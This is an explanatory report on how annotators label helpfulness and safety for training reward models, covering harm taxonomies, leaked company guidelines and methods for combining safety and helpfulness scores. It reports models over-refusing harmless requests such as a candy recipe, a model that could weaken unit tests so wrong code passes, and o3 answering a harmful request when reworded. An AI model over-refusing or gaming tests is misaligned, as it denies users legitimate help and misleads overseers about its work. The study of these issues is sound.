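Preference strength can also be useful after weak preferences have been removed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the training loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so clear preferences changed the reward model more. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. Meta's earlier method, which required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, did no better than ignoring strength. These results come from fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so they don't contradict Meta's finding that its method added little at scale.

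### OpenAI's Project Lily

The most recent evidence about OpenAI's rules comes from leaked documents. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes instruction guides for hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The ratings run from one to seven, according to *Inside Project Lily*, IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation.

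Writing the summary first makes annotators commit to one reading of the request before they see how the model interpreted it. If Asha and Tom had done this, a reviewer could have seen that they disagreed about what the user wanted, not about cooking. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may help them guess the user's intent but exposes more private information.

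One guide says an excellent response should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as if it were a person. IBTimes Australia reports that other goals include fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Warmth and flattery can be hard to tell apart. If a user shares a weak poem and the response praises its best line without mentioning its faults, one annotator may see kindness and another flattery. The published quotations don't show how the guide settles such cases.

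Contractors must escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information, though Cox does not describe what happens to those tasks next. HelpSteer3 annotators only flagged and skipped such tasks, without escalating them.

### Tests and expert rubrics

Programs can do part of the judging for some tasks. Meta generated about a million synthetic coding dialogues for Llama 3 and checked the answers automatically. A parser and a linter, which scan code without running it, caught syntax errors and undefined variables. The model also wrote unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. If a solution failed, the model revised it, and Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

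Passing tests doesn't guarantee that the code is right. After a failed test, the model could change the code or the test, so it could make a wrong solution pass by weakening the test. Tests are also less useful for judging explanations and documentation, and they can't always run on the code in ordinary chats, where a user may want pseudocode or a small edit to a larger program. HelpSteer3's programmers looked at comments and readability, which tests don't measure.

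For ordinary coding chats, Meta had an earlier version of Llama 3 grade each response pass or fail on correctness and on style, and kept only those that passed both. At first, this filtering made the trained model worse on benchmarks, mainly because it removed many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised some responses to hard prompts until they passed.

Expert-written rubrics, which developers used as rewards in 2025 and 2026, extend this kind of checklist to fields such as law and medicine. A rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, with points for each item. A lawyer might give five points for stating the right notice period for a tenancy and three for mentioning an exception, and take away four for inventing a statute. A model checks each answer against the list, and the reward is the answer's score divided by the maximum score. An answer with the right period but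 no exception would get 5 out of 8, or 0.63. If it also invented a statute, it would get 1 out of 8, or 0.13.

An expert writes a rubric once per prompt instead of judging every comparison, and the developer can reuse it for any number of answers. But the expert has to predict what good and bad answers will contain. A rubric may give few points to a sound answer that takes an unexpected approach, and it can reward a poor answer that mentions every item. The expert also has to settle disagreements in advance. A cook writing a rubric for the egg question would have to decide whether to give more points for a single number or for the cooking instructions.

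## What do safety guidelines ask annotators to judge?

NVIDIA's annotators skipped the novelist's question about a makeshift bomb, but safety annotators can't, because someone has to decide which answers to such questions are acceptable. Their guidelines usually start from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to look for, sometimes with severity levels. Annotators also need to know where discussing a harm becomes enabling it, what response the model should give in each case, and what it must not do in any context.

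The fullest published safety annotation guideline is in an appendix to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a Peking University paper that released about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. The dataset succeeds the same group's BeaverTails, which relied on human annotators alone. Three companies' guidelines are known only because journalists obtained them.

### Nineteen categories of harm

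PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 harm categories, five more than Dai and colleagues used for Safe RLHF. Nine mostly concern harm to people: violence, physical harm, psychological harm, mental manipulation, human trafficking, sexual content, insults, discrimination and privacy violations. The other ten are drugs, cybercrime, economic crime, white-collar crime, copyright, national security, public order, public health, environmental damage and animal abuse.

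Annotators can apply several categories to one pair. For example, an answer explaining how a company could secretly bribe an official was labeled as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. Annotators should consider what might follow from an answer but "avoid excessive extrapolation", and they may leave out a category if its harm is much smaller than the others'. The guideline sets no threshold for either rule, so two careful annotators could easily list different categories.

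The categories also overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and insults and discrimination had a correlation of 0.36. Ji and colleagues found that finer categories were harder to keep distinct. The overlap matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether an answer is safe, but filtering by category requires annotators to agree on the category.

The taxonomy also shaped the prompts. Language models wrote 77.6 per cent of them, one category at a time, using the researchers' examples and rules. All of BeaverTails' prompts came from the internet, which Ji and colleagues say may have left some categories with few examples. Generating prompts by category helps with that, but a harm missing from the taxonomy will probably be rare in the prompts too. The researchers accept that their list may be incomplete, and say that legal, medical and financial uses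 need extra annotation by experts.

Some categories depend on local law and politics. Under national security, the guideline lists inciting and organising regional independence as severe harm, alongside espionage, yet Scotland held a lawful referendum on independence in 2014. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that regions differ in what they consider harmful, but anyone who trains a model on these labels also adopts the guideline's definition of harm.

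### How severe is the harm?

Annotators give each unsafe pair one of three severity levels, depending on how far the harm spreads and who would have to deal with it. To define the levels, Ji and colleagues drew on film, television and video game ratings, US emergency management and Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models.

| Level | Impact | Who has to respond | Drugs example | Privacy example |
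|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken | The people affected | Having a very small amount for personal use | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage, possibly an individual's death, and possibly illegal | Government or professionals | Small-scale street dealing | Disclosing health or financial records without permission |
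| Severe | Serious, far-reaching damage to groups | National or international bodies | An international trafficking network | Leaking millions of sensitive records |

An individual's death can count as moderate harm because the top level is for harm to large groups. About 72.5 per cent of the unsafe pairs were moderate, 14 per cent severe and 13.5 per cent minor.

The guideline's definitions sometimes conflict with its examples. It defines minor harm as breaking no law, yet its minor examples include leaving a restaurant without paying and small-scale online extortion. In one worked case, a pupil asks how to punish a classmate by force, and the model suggests ambushing him with an iron rod. The guideline rates this as minor because the injuries probably wouldn't be life-threatening. But the attack is illegal, and the guideline elsewhere rates serious injuries from individual violence as moderate.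 Annotators could therefore rate a similar response as moderate or minor, depending on whether they follow the definitions or the worked case.

Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, and its results suggest that severity is harder to judge than safety. The classifier separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93 per cent accuracy, but it recognised 85 per cent of moderate cases, 64 per cent of severe ones and 47 per cent of minor ones. The lower scores for minor and severe cases could be due to unclear boundaries between severity levels or to the smaller number of examples.

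Even imperfect severity levels can help a developer respond in proportion, for instance by blocking severe cases and only monitoring minor ones. But two answers at the same level may differ in how much they help someone do harm, so annotators still have to say which is safer unless the two are almost identical.

### Judging the question with the answer

Annotators judge each question and answer as a pair. They check the pair against all 19 categories and mark it safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in every one, which in practice means that the answer doesn't advance the harm. If a user asks how to bribe an official, and the model explains that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting a lawyer, the pair is safe. A filter that scores each text separately might still flag the question.

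The same approach can catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. The answer that gave a parent the adult painkiller dose, for instance, would fit the physical harm category, which covers unintentional injury.

The wrong dose is unsafe because it is incorrect, although the guideline describes safety as independent of correctness. The guideline itself notes that bomb-making instructions, by contrast, are less safe the more accurate and complete they are. Annotators need to know enough to recognise both cases. When judging quality, they may set aside questions that need expert knowledge, but the safety instructions include no similar rule.

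A broad definition of harm can also make a guideline strict. One of the examples of an unsafe response is a plain list of swear words, given to a user who asked for one. The list might offend someone, but a language learner or a parent could have good reason to want it. HelpSteer2's rule on curse words was just as strict.

### GPT-4 labels first

People labelled the BeaverTails pairs without help from a model. Ji and colleagues write that their past annotations were inconsistent even after extensive training, so for PKU-SafeRLHF they had GPT-4 label each pair first and explain its reasoning. The 28 annotators saw this analysis next to the answer and could accept or change the label. The researchers kept human annotators partly because models often refuse to discuss sensitive material, which makes them unreliable for labelling it on their own.

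This saves reading time, but an annotator who sees a confident explanation first may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen alone. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 82.3 per cent of labels, but some of that agreement may come from annotators deferring to GPT-4. GPT-4 also did the first spot check of finished batches, so it could have approved labels that repeated its own mistakes. A better test would have some annotators label the same pairs without seeing GPT-4's output.

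### One preference or two

Once the answers had safety labels, annotators compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. For the dual-preference data, they chose the more helpful answer and the safer answer separately, as in Safe RLHF. For the single-preference data, they weighed helpfulness and safety together and chose one answer.

The helpfulness rules required annotators to judge how helpful an answer was separately from whether it was harmful. In one example, two answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one counts as more helpful because it gives the same information. In another, both answers refuse to help a user injure someone with acid, and the one that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice counts as more helpful.

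Annotators didn't always prefer the answer that did what the user asked. In the bribery case, they preferred the lawful answer for both helpfulness and safety. That is reasonable, since a company facing a lawsuit may well be better served by a lawyer, but it means that their view of the user's real interests influenced the helpfulness judgement, which was supposed to exclude safety.

Ji and colleagues trained three small models on single preferences and on dual preferences, then compared each trained model with its starting point. On helpfulness, the trained models won 81.4 to 84.3 per cent of comparisons with single preferences and 87.3 to 87.8 per cent with dual preferences. On harmlessness, they won 86.1 to 88.6 per cent with single preferences and 86.5 to 94.0 per cent with dual preferences. For one of the three models, dual preferences made almost no difference to harmlessness.

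As in the earlier Safe RLHF comparison, the researchers used a different training method for each kind of data, which could account for some of the difference. But the single-preference models did well here, while Dai and colleagues' single-preference model remained much more harmful than the model it was compared with. Perhaps it helped that annotators already had the safety labels and GPT-4's analysis when they made their overall choice.

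### Surge AI's safety guidance

Surge AI supplies human training data to AI developers and recruits contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. In July 2025, Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) described an 83-page guideline, last updated in July 2024, that Surge had left open to anyone with the link.

Many of its rules distinguish describing a harm from enabling it. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but if the user asks how people break into office buildings, it may give a high-level explanation. It may also discuss how manufacturers make guns and how different kinds compare, but it must not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun.

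The change from "I" to "people" is weak evidence of what a user intends, since a security manager could ask the "I" version and a burglar could ask the other. The limit on detail matters more, because a general account of building security gives a burglar little that isn't obvious. Annotators therefore have to look at the answer as well as the question, though they must decide for themselves how much detail "high-level" allows. PKU-SafeRLHF seems stricter. Its examples of unsafe responses include fairly general tips on shoplifting, although the user in that example wanted them for personal use.

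The guidance also covers what the chatbot should do instead. If a user asks for a joke about gay people, it should offer one that isn't insulting, because the user may only want harmless humour. If a user asks for an essay accusing gay people of forcing an agenda on others, it should refuse, because writing the essay would require attacking the group.

Surge banned all medical advice. The chatbot had to give what the guidance called a "punt disclaimer", saying that it couldn't advise and that the user should see a professional. A flat ban is easy to apply consistently, and it would have stopped the model from giving the parent a dangerous dose, but it would also have stopped the model from giving the correct one.

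Contractors had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a digital labour researcher whom Inc. interviewed, saw this as a sign of faith in technology. But the rule may simply reflect the difference between talking about a danger and causing one, since predicting an AI takeover doesn't help anyone bring it about.

Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its provocative examples helped models learn what danger looks like. Surge may well have written the first version years earlier, but it updated the document only a year before the article appeared and, according to Inc., gave the guidance to contract workers. Surge's clients included Google and OpenAI, but it isn't clear which chatbots, if any, learned from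 these rules.

Another difficulty is that "illegal" is a vague standard when laws differ between countries, as Futurism pointed out. Contractors in two countries could both apply Surge's ban on encouraging crime correctly and still disagree. PKU-SafeRLHF has the same problem because its severity levels depend partly on whether an act breaks the law.

### Scale AI's harmful prompts

In April 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked training documents from Scale AI and its freelance platform, Outlier. The documents showed how freelancers wrote harmful requests to test models in order to make them safer.

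According to a summary of the investigation in Ground News' *How do you stop AI from spreading abuse?* (2025), the freelancers' prompts covered suicide, abuse and terrorism. The documents told them to "stay creative" but set one limit.

Inc. reports that Scale began restricting access to its documents after Business Insider pointed out that outsiders could open them.

### Meta's content standards

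Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" runs to more than 200 pages, compared with 83 for Surge's guidance. Reuters published details of Meta's document on 14 August 2025, and Meta confirmed it was genuine. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025) carries the Reuters story. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

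Staff and contractors used the standards to decide whether a chatbot's behaviour was acceptable. Under the standards, acceptable outputs aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". For instance, if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, it would be acceptable for the chatbot to draw her holding an enormous fish instead.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that in practice Meta wouldn't adjust its model in response to an answer that was acceptable but unfortunate. He also said that Meta was using the document to train the model.

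Some of Meta's rules were conditional. A chatbot could write something false, even a damaging claim about a living member of the British royal family, if it said the claim was untrue. It could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with words such as "I recommend". This rule was narrower than Surge's ban on all medical advice, so a reply that explained a medicine's label and suggested checking with a pharmacist might pass under Meta's rule but fail under Surge's.

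The two companies also treated attacks on groups differently. Meta prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for a protected characteristic, and its examples of acceptable content included an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Surge required a refusal for the essay attacking gay people. A contractor who moved from one project to the other might have to give very similar requests the opposite label.

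The most widely criticised rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. The rules limited sexual descriptions of children under 13 but allowed other comments on a child's attractiveness. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta removed the parts that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted enforcement had been inconsistent.

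Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about. It declined to comment on the examples about race and the royal family or to release the updated document. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate and described new restrictions for teenagers as "interim changes".

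TechBriefly's *Meta AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) reported that by the end of September 2025, Business Insider had obtained revised rules for the contractors who train Meta's chatbots. The rules barred anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also banned advice to minors about intimacy, and romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, chatbots could still discuss abuse as a subject. This matters because a child who has been abused may need to ask about it.

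The new prohibitions still require some judgement. Annotators can easily see that a user has asked the chatbot to play a minor, but to apply the rules about users who are minors, they have to infer the user's age from the conversation if the task doesn't include it.

### Whose judgement counts?

Meta's standards defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, whereas Anthropic in 2022 had relied on annotators' intuition. Surge's approach was in between. It gave contractors rules, but told those who marked something unsafe when they personally thought it was fine, "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it." According to the introduction to its guidance, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before.

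This let contractors use their own views as a check against being too strict, but the same passage included no invitation to question an answer that the rules allowed and they thought dangerous. The emphasis makes sense after a policy is relaxed, because people who learned the stricter rules are likely to keep applying them. It would be less suitable for a new project, where contractors may be just as likely to miss harms as to exaggerate them.

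Developers are responsible for what the model does, and binding rules help them correct bad labels. They can trace a bad label either to an annotator who broke a rule or to the rule itself.

But the rules themselves can be wrong. A contractor who followed Meta's standards exactly would have approved romantic conversations with children, and a reviewer checking for compliance would have found no error. More training on the rules would only have made contractors approve such conversations more reliably. Most people would have noticed the problem if they had used their own judgement.

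Every guideline leaves some decisions to personal judgement. Le Bonniec told Inc. that annotators have to work out whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intent, and that the rules leave a large grey area. Under Surge's guidance, annotators still had to decide whether a joke was insulting or an explanation too detailed. Even annotators who try to follow the rules exactly will use their own views in such cases, and the developer may not learn where they did so.

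It would be better for annotators to apply the rule and separately flag any case where they think it gives the wrong result. Labels would stay consistent with the policy, and the policy's writers would learn about its mistakes from the people who apply it every day. Peking University's annotation platform had part of this arrangement. Its handbook explained contentious cases, so the researchers could clarify a rule for everyone instead of leaving each annotator to interpret it alone.

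## What happens when a request is both useful and risky?

An annotator judging helpfulness and an annotator judging safety can both follow their guidelines and prefer opposite answers to the same request. Training requires a single judgment, so a developer that collects the labels separately has to combine them. Annotators can do this by weighing both qualities in one overall choice, as OpenAI's annotators did in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Otherwise, the training algorithm uses a formula to combine a helpfulness score and a safety score.

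### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes both Meta's labelling procedure and its formula. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, and chose one. In the helpfulness task, they judged how well each response met the request. In the safety task, they wrote adversarial prompts that combined a risky topic, such as theft or medical advice, with a method of attack, such as role play or a false premise, and chose the safer response under Meta's guidelines. A good response would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then add further information if possible.

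Meta also collected a label for whether each response in a safety pair was safe. In 18 per cent of pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47 per cent both were safe, and in 35 per cent neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. Many of these choices were probably mistakes. But some annotators may have thought the safe response was needlessly cautious, and a developer worried about over-refusal would want to know that.

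Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected a single model to struggle to learn both. Its test results only partly support this. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model matched annotators' choices 63.2 per cent of the time and the safety model 56.2 per cent. On safety pairs, the safety model's lead was smaller, at 64.5 per cent to 62.8 per cent, perhaps because the helpfulness model had also trained on some safety comparisons. These figures don't show how well a single model trained on all the data would have performed.

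*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) further supports Meta's choice. In its experiments, reward models trained on both kinds of data did not consistently match models trained on one kind. Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic in 2022, when they found that a large reward model could learn both.

During reinforcement learning, Meta gave each response one of its two scores, which both ran from 0 to 1:

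- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, in every other case

Suppose a prompt has no tag. Response A answers in full and scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Response B is more guarded and scores 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety. A would rank higher on a simple average, by 0.525 to 0.50. Under Meta's rule, A gets its safety score of 0.10 because that score is below 0.15. B gets its helpfulness score of 0.30, so it ranks higher. Meta then rescaled the scores to keep training stable, which doesn't change their order.

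The reward depends heavily on the tag. In one of Meta's examples, a response explaining how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Its reward would be 0.21 if Meta had tagged the prompt and 0.98 if not. The threshold matters just as much. A safety score of 0.14 would fall below it, and the reward would then be 0.14 even without a tag, so a small error by the reward model can turn a very high reward into a very low one.

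Meta chose 0.15 after checking it on its safety test set. About 89 per cent of the responses below that score were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all the unsafe responses. The test prompts were adversarial, and unsafe responses to ordinary prompts are much rarer, so a larger share of the responses flagged there would probably be harmless. The newsletter Interconnects criticised how the rule handles responses with one high score and one low one, and said the method needed more work.

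### Safe RLHF's limit on average cost

Safe RLHF, also from 2023, has no threshold for individual responses. Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on the model's average cost, the score that their second model gave for harm. The objective is to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number the developer chooses, and a larger d makes the limit stricter.

Comparisons alone couldn't support a limit like this, because a score of zero would have no particular meaning. The safe-or-unsafe labels give zero a meaning, because training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above it and the cost of safe ones below it.

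The algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against a response. In effect, each response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a guarded answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.5, the full answer scores 2 and the guarded one 1.5. When λ is 1, the full answer scores 1 and the guarded one 2. If the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and guarded answers start to score higher. Once the model is back within the limit, λ falls, which reduces the pressure to become even more cautious.

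The limit is weak because it applies to an average. Four responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 4 average zero, so with d at zero a model could meet the limit while giving one very harmful answer in five. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every possible response, but relaxed it because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Llama 2's rule checks each response, but it misses many unsafe ones.

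The average also depends on which prompts the developer uses. More red-team prompts tend to raise the average cost and therefore λ, which applies to every prompt, including harmless ones. So the same value of d can produce a more cautious model if the prompts are more hostile.

### Borderline prompts and over-refusal

Some borderline prompts only sound dangerous. Meta tested Llama 2 on 210 of them, including a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet. One version of the model misread the request and refused because crack is an illegal drug. Other borderline prompts have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a question about how to start a car without a key. A model may interpret that question correctly and still lack information about who is asking.

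Meta used borderline prompts like the Christmas crack one to test whether safety data causes over-refusal. It trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, varying the share of its roughly 100,000 safety examples from none to all. More safety data made the model much safer on adversarial prompts, and its average helpfulness score stayed the same. But false refusals on the borderline set rose with the amount of safety data, ranging from 15 to 27 per cent, a difference of about 25 prompts.

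False refusals never exceeded about 0.05 per cent on Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts. Over-refusal can therefore be common on borderline requests but almost invisible in an overall average, so a developer has to test for it separately.

Llama 2's rule for combining scores could make the problem worse, because it ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts. One of Meta's test prompts asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data wrongly described it as a Thai dish, and its response scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version trained on all the safety data lectured the user about sexual activity with inanimate objects, and its response scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If Meta had tagged this prompt, the rule would have given the lecture a much higher reward than the other response.

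For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta collected borderline prompts for both training and testing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, these prompts closely resembled the adversarial ones, but the demonstrations answered them helpfully. In one test example, a user asks how to steal the spotlight from an attention-seeking friend. A model trained on both prompts like this and real requests for help with theft can't rely on the word "steal" alone to determine which to refuse.

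Meta measured the results by how often the model broke the safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it declined to help when a safe, useful answer was possible (the false refusal rate). A model can easily do well on one of these, since refusing everything gives a violation rate of zero. Each language or capability had a benchmark of more than 4,000 adversarial and borderline prompts.

Meta adjusted the mix of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples to balance the two rates, and used more borderline examples in the harder risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe. It was also harder to balance, because larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The published results compare mixes and model sizes but don't isolate how much the borderline prompts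 helped. Meta's benchmarks are also internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the rates.

Another of Meta's experiments suggests that it is better to judge risk by the model's response than by the prompt. Meta tested Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters harmful text, with the largest Llama 3 model. When it filtered English prompts, violations fell by 76 per cent, but false refusals rose by 95 per cent. When it filtered responses instead, violations fell by 75 per cent and false refusals rose by only 25 per cent. The response filter stopped almost as many violations and added far fewer false refusals, presumably because it could check whether the answer itself was harmful. These are relative changes, so a 95 per cent rise nearly doubles a rate that may have been low to begin with.

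### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI made a similar change to its training in 2025. Its models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this approach fails in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

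Safe completions move the safety decision from the user's request to the model's output. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour changed too. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse requests that came too close to asking for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. A user who asks about car thieves' most effective methods can now get a broad overview of the well-known ones. Explicit intent still matters, so a user who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

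In reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. The table applies this to Responses A and B and to a flat refusal, C. The scores are invented, and different developers' reward models wouldn't produce comparable numbers.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Simple average | Llama 2 rule, no tag | Llama 2 rule, tag | Product |
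|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| B, guarded answer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| C, flat refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The product is highest for B, and there is no threshold at which the reward jumps. A also scores higher than the flat refusal, which looks alarming. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving severe or definite violations a safety score of zero, which makes their reward zero however helpful they are. It also counts indirect help, such as an explanation or a lawful alternative, as part of helpfulness. If C included reasons and a useful suggestion, its helpfulness might rise to 0.50 and its reward to 0.475, the highest of the three.

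To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe responses scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

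The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal. The scale gives 1 to a flat refusal and 2 to a response that offers safety education, so a model trained to add such advice will gain a point without answering any more questions. The small gain on benign prompts is more relevant, but the researchers averaged helpfulness only over responses graded safe, so the two versions' averages may cover somewhat different prompts.

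Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared the two versions' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion responses safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent, and tended to prefer it when asked which response better balanced safety and helpfulness.

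OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions, and GPT-5's mistakes were less severe than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only some of the difference.

Other researchers have since tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity as it writes, so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This could make refusals more useful, but a model that refuses harmless requests, such as one for a recipe for the candy called Christmas crack, would still refuse them.

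### Does separate safety data cause over-refusal?

Several experiments besides Meta's link safety training to over-refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a LLaMA model substantially safer by adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3 per cent of its fine-tuning data. Models trained on too many of these demonstrations began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training let two models resist more than 90 per cent of attacks, but also led models to refuse over 20 per cent of prompts that only seemed toxic.

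The likely mechanism is that learning to refuse a harmful request makes a model more likely to refuse other requests it represents in a similar way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this by removing the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts. For example, "How do I open a locked door so I can rob the house?" would become a question about opening a locked door. The harmless prompts that models wrongly refused were closer to these edited prompts, in the models' internal representations, than the harmless prompts they answered were.

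This could happen whether annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately or together, if the data has few harmless questions about locks. Separate collection makes that gap more likely because safety annotators write attacks while helpfulness annotators write about other things. Llama 3's borderline prompts fill the gap without merging the two tasks.

The way demonstrations are written can also affect how often a model falsely refuses, even when safety datasets are the same size. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. Models trained only on the reasons had the fewest false refusals, and this held as the safety dataset grew from 256 to 2,048 examples.

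Some direct evidence also favours keeping the two judgements apart. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate reward for completing harmless and ambiguous ones gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than a single preference reward for everything. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining them afterwards. This produced fewer refusals than methods based on RLHF, which the researchers suspect optimise too hard for harmlessness. Both results suggest that how a developer combines the judgements matters more than whether it collected them separately.

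Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF, which is close to a direct test of separation. But their main results measure helpfulness and harmlessness, not false refusals, so the claim that separation itself causes over-refusal remains unproven. The evidence against safety data made up mostly of attacks and refusals is much stronger.

The guideline can also contribute to needless refusals. Llama 2's safety annotators had to choose the safest response, and refusing to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy, is just as safe as giving it. Annotators following that instruction have no reason to prefer the recipe unless the guideline also counts a needless refusal as a fault.

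## How is annotators' work checked before training?

Developers and vendors try to catch bad labels before they reach the reward model. They begin by testing applicants and end by auditing finished batches, though not every project uses every stage. Research papers, one vendor's advice to its customers and leaked documents each describe some of these stages.

### Screening applicants

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI needed annotators who could handle real customer prompts, including sensitive ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose them from a pool of candidates using four criteria.

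Candidate annotators flagged sensitive speech in a set of prompts and responses. Sensitive speech meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had labelled the same set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same for a task in which candidates ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality.

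Candidates also wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer, and researchers rated each demonstration from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could recognise offensive content about many groups but couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

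The researchers aimed for at least 75 per cent agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. They treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively, though from anonymised results.

The 75 per cent figure for flagging is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test was sensitive, which Ouyang and colleagues don't report. If 20 items in 100 were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers on 80 and pass, but if 50 were sensitive, the same candidate would agree on only 50 and fail. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa account for this. The demonstrations gave OpenAI some protection, since a person who notices nothing sensitive would probably answer sensitive prompts poorly.

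Developers can screen annotators for capability data partly by their qualifications, as NVIDIA did when it recruited programmers and scientists. No degree shows that someone can spot a veiled threat, so developers have to test candidates for safety work on real examples. Candidates may then see disturbing material before they are hired, so any warning has to come before the test.

### Training and calibration

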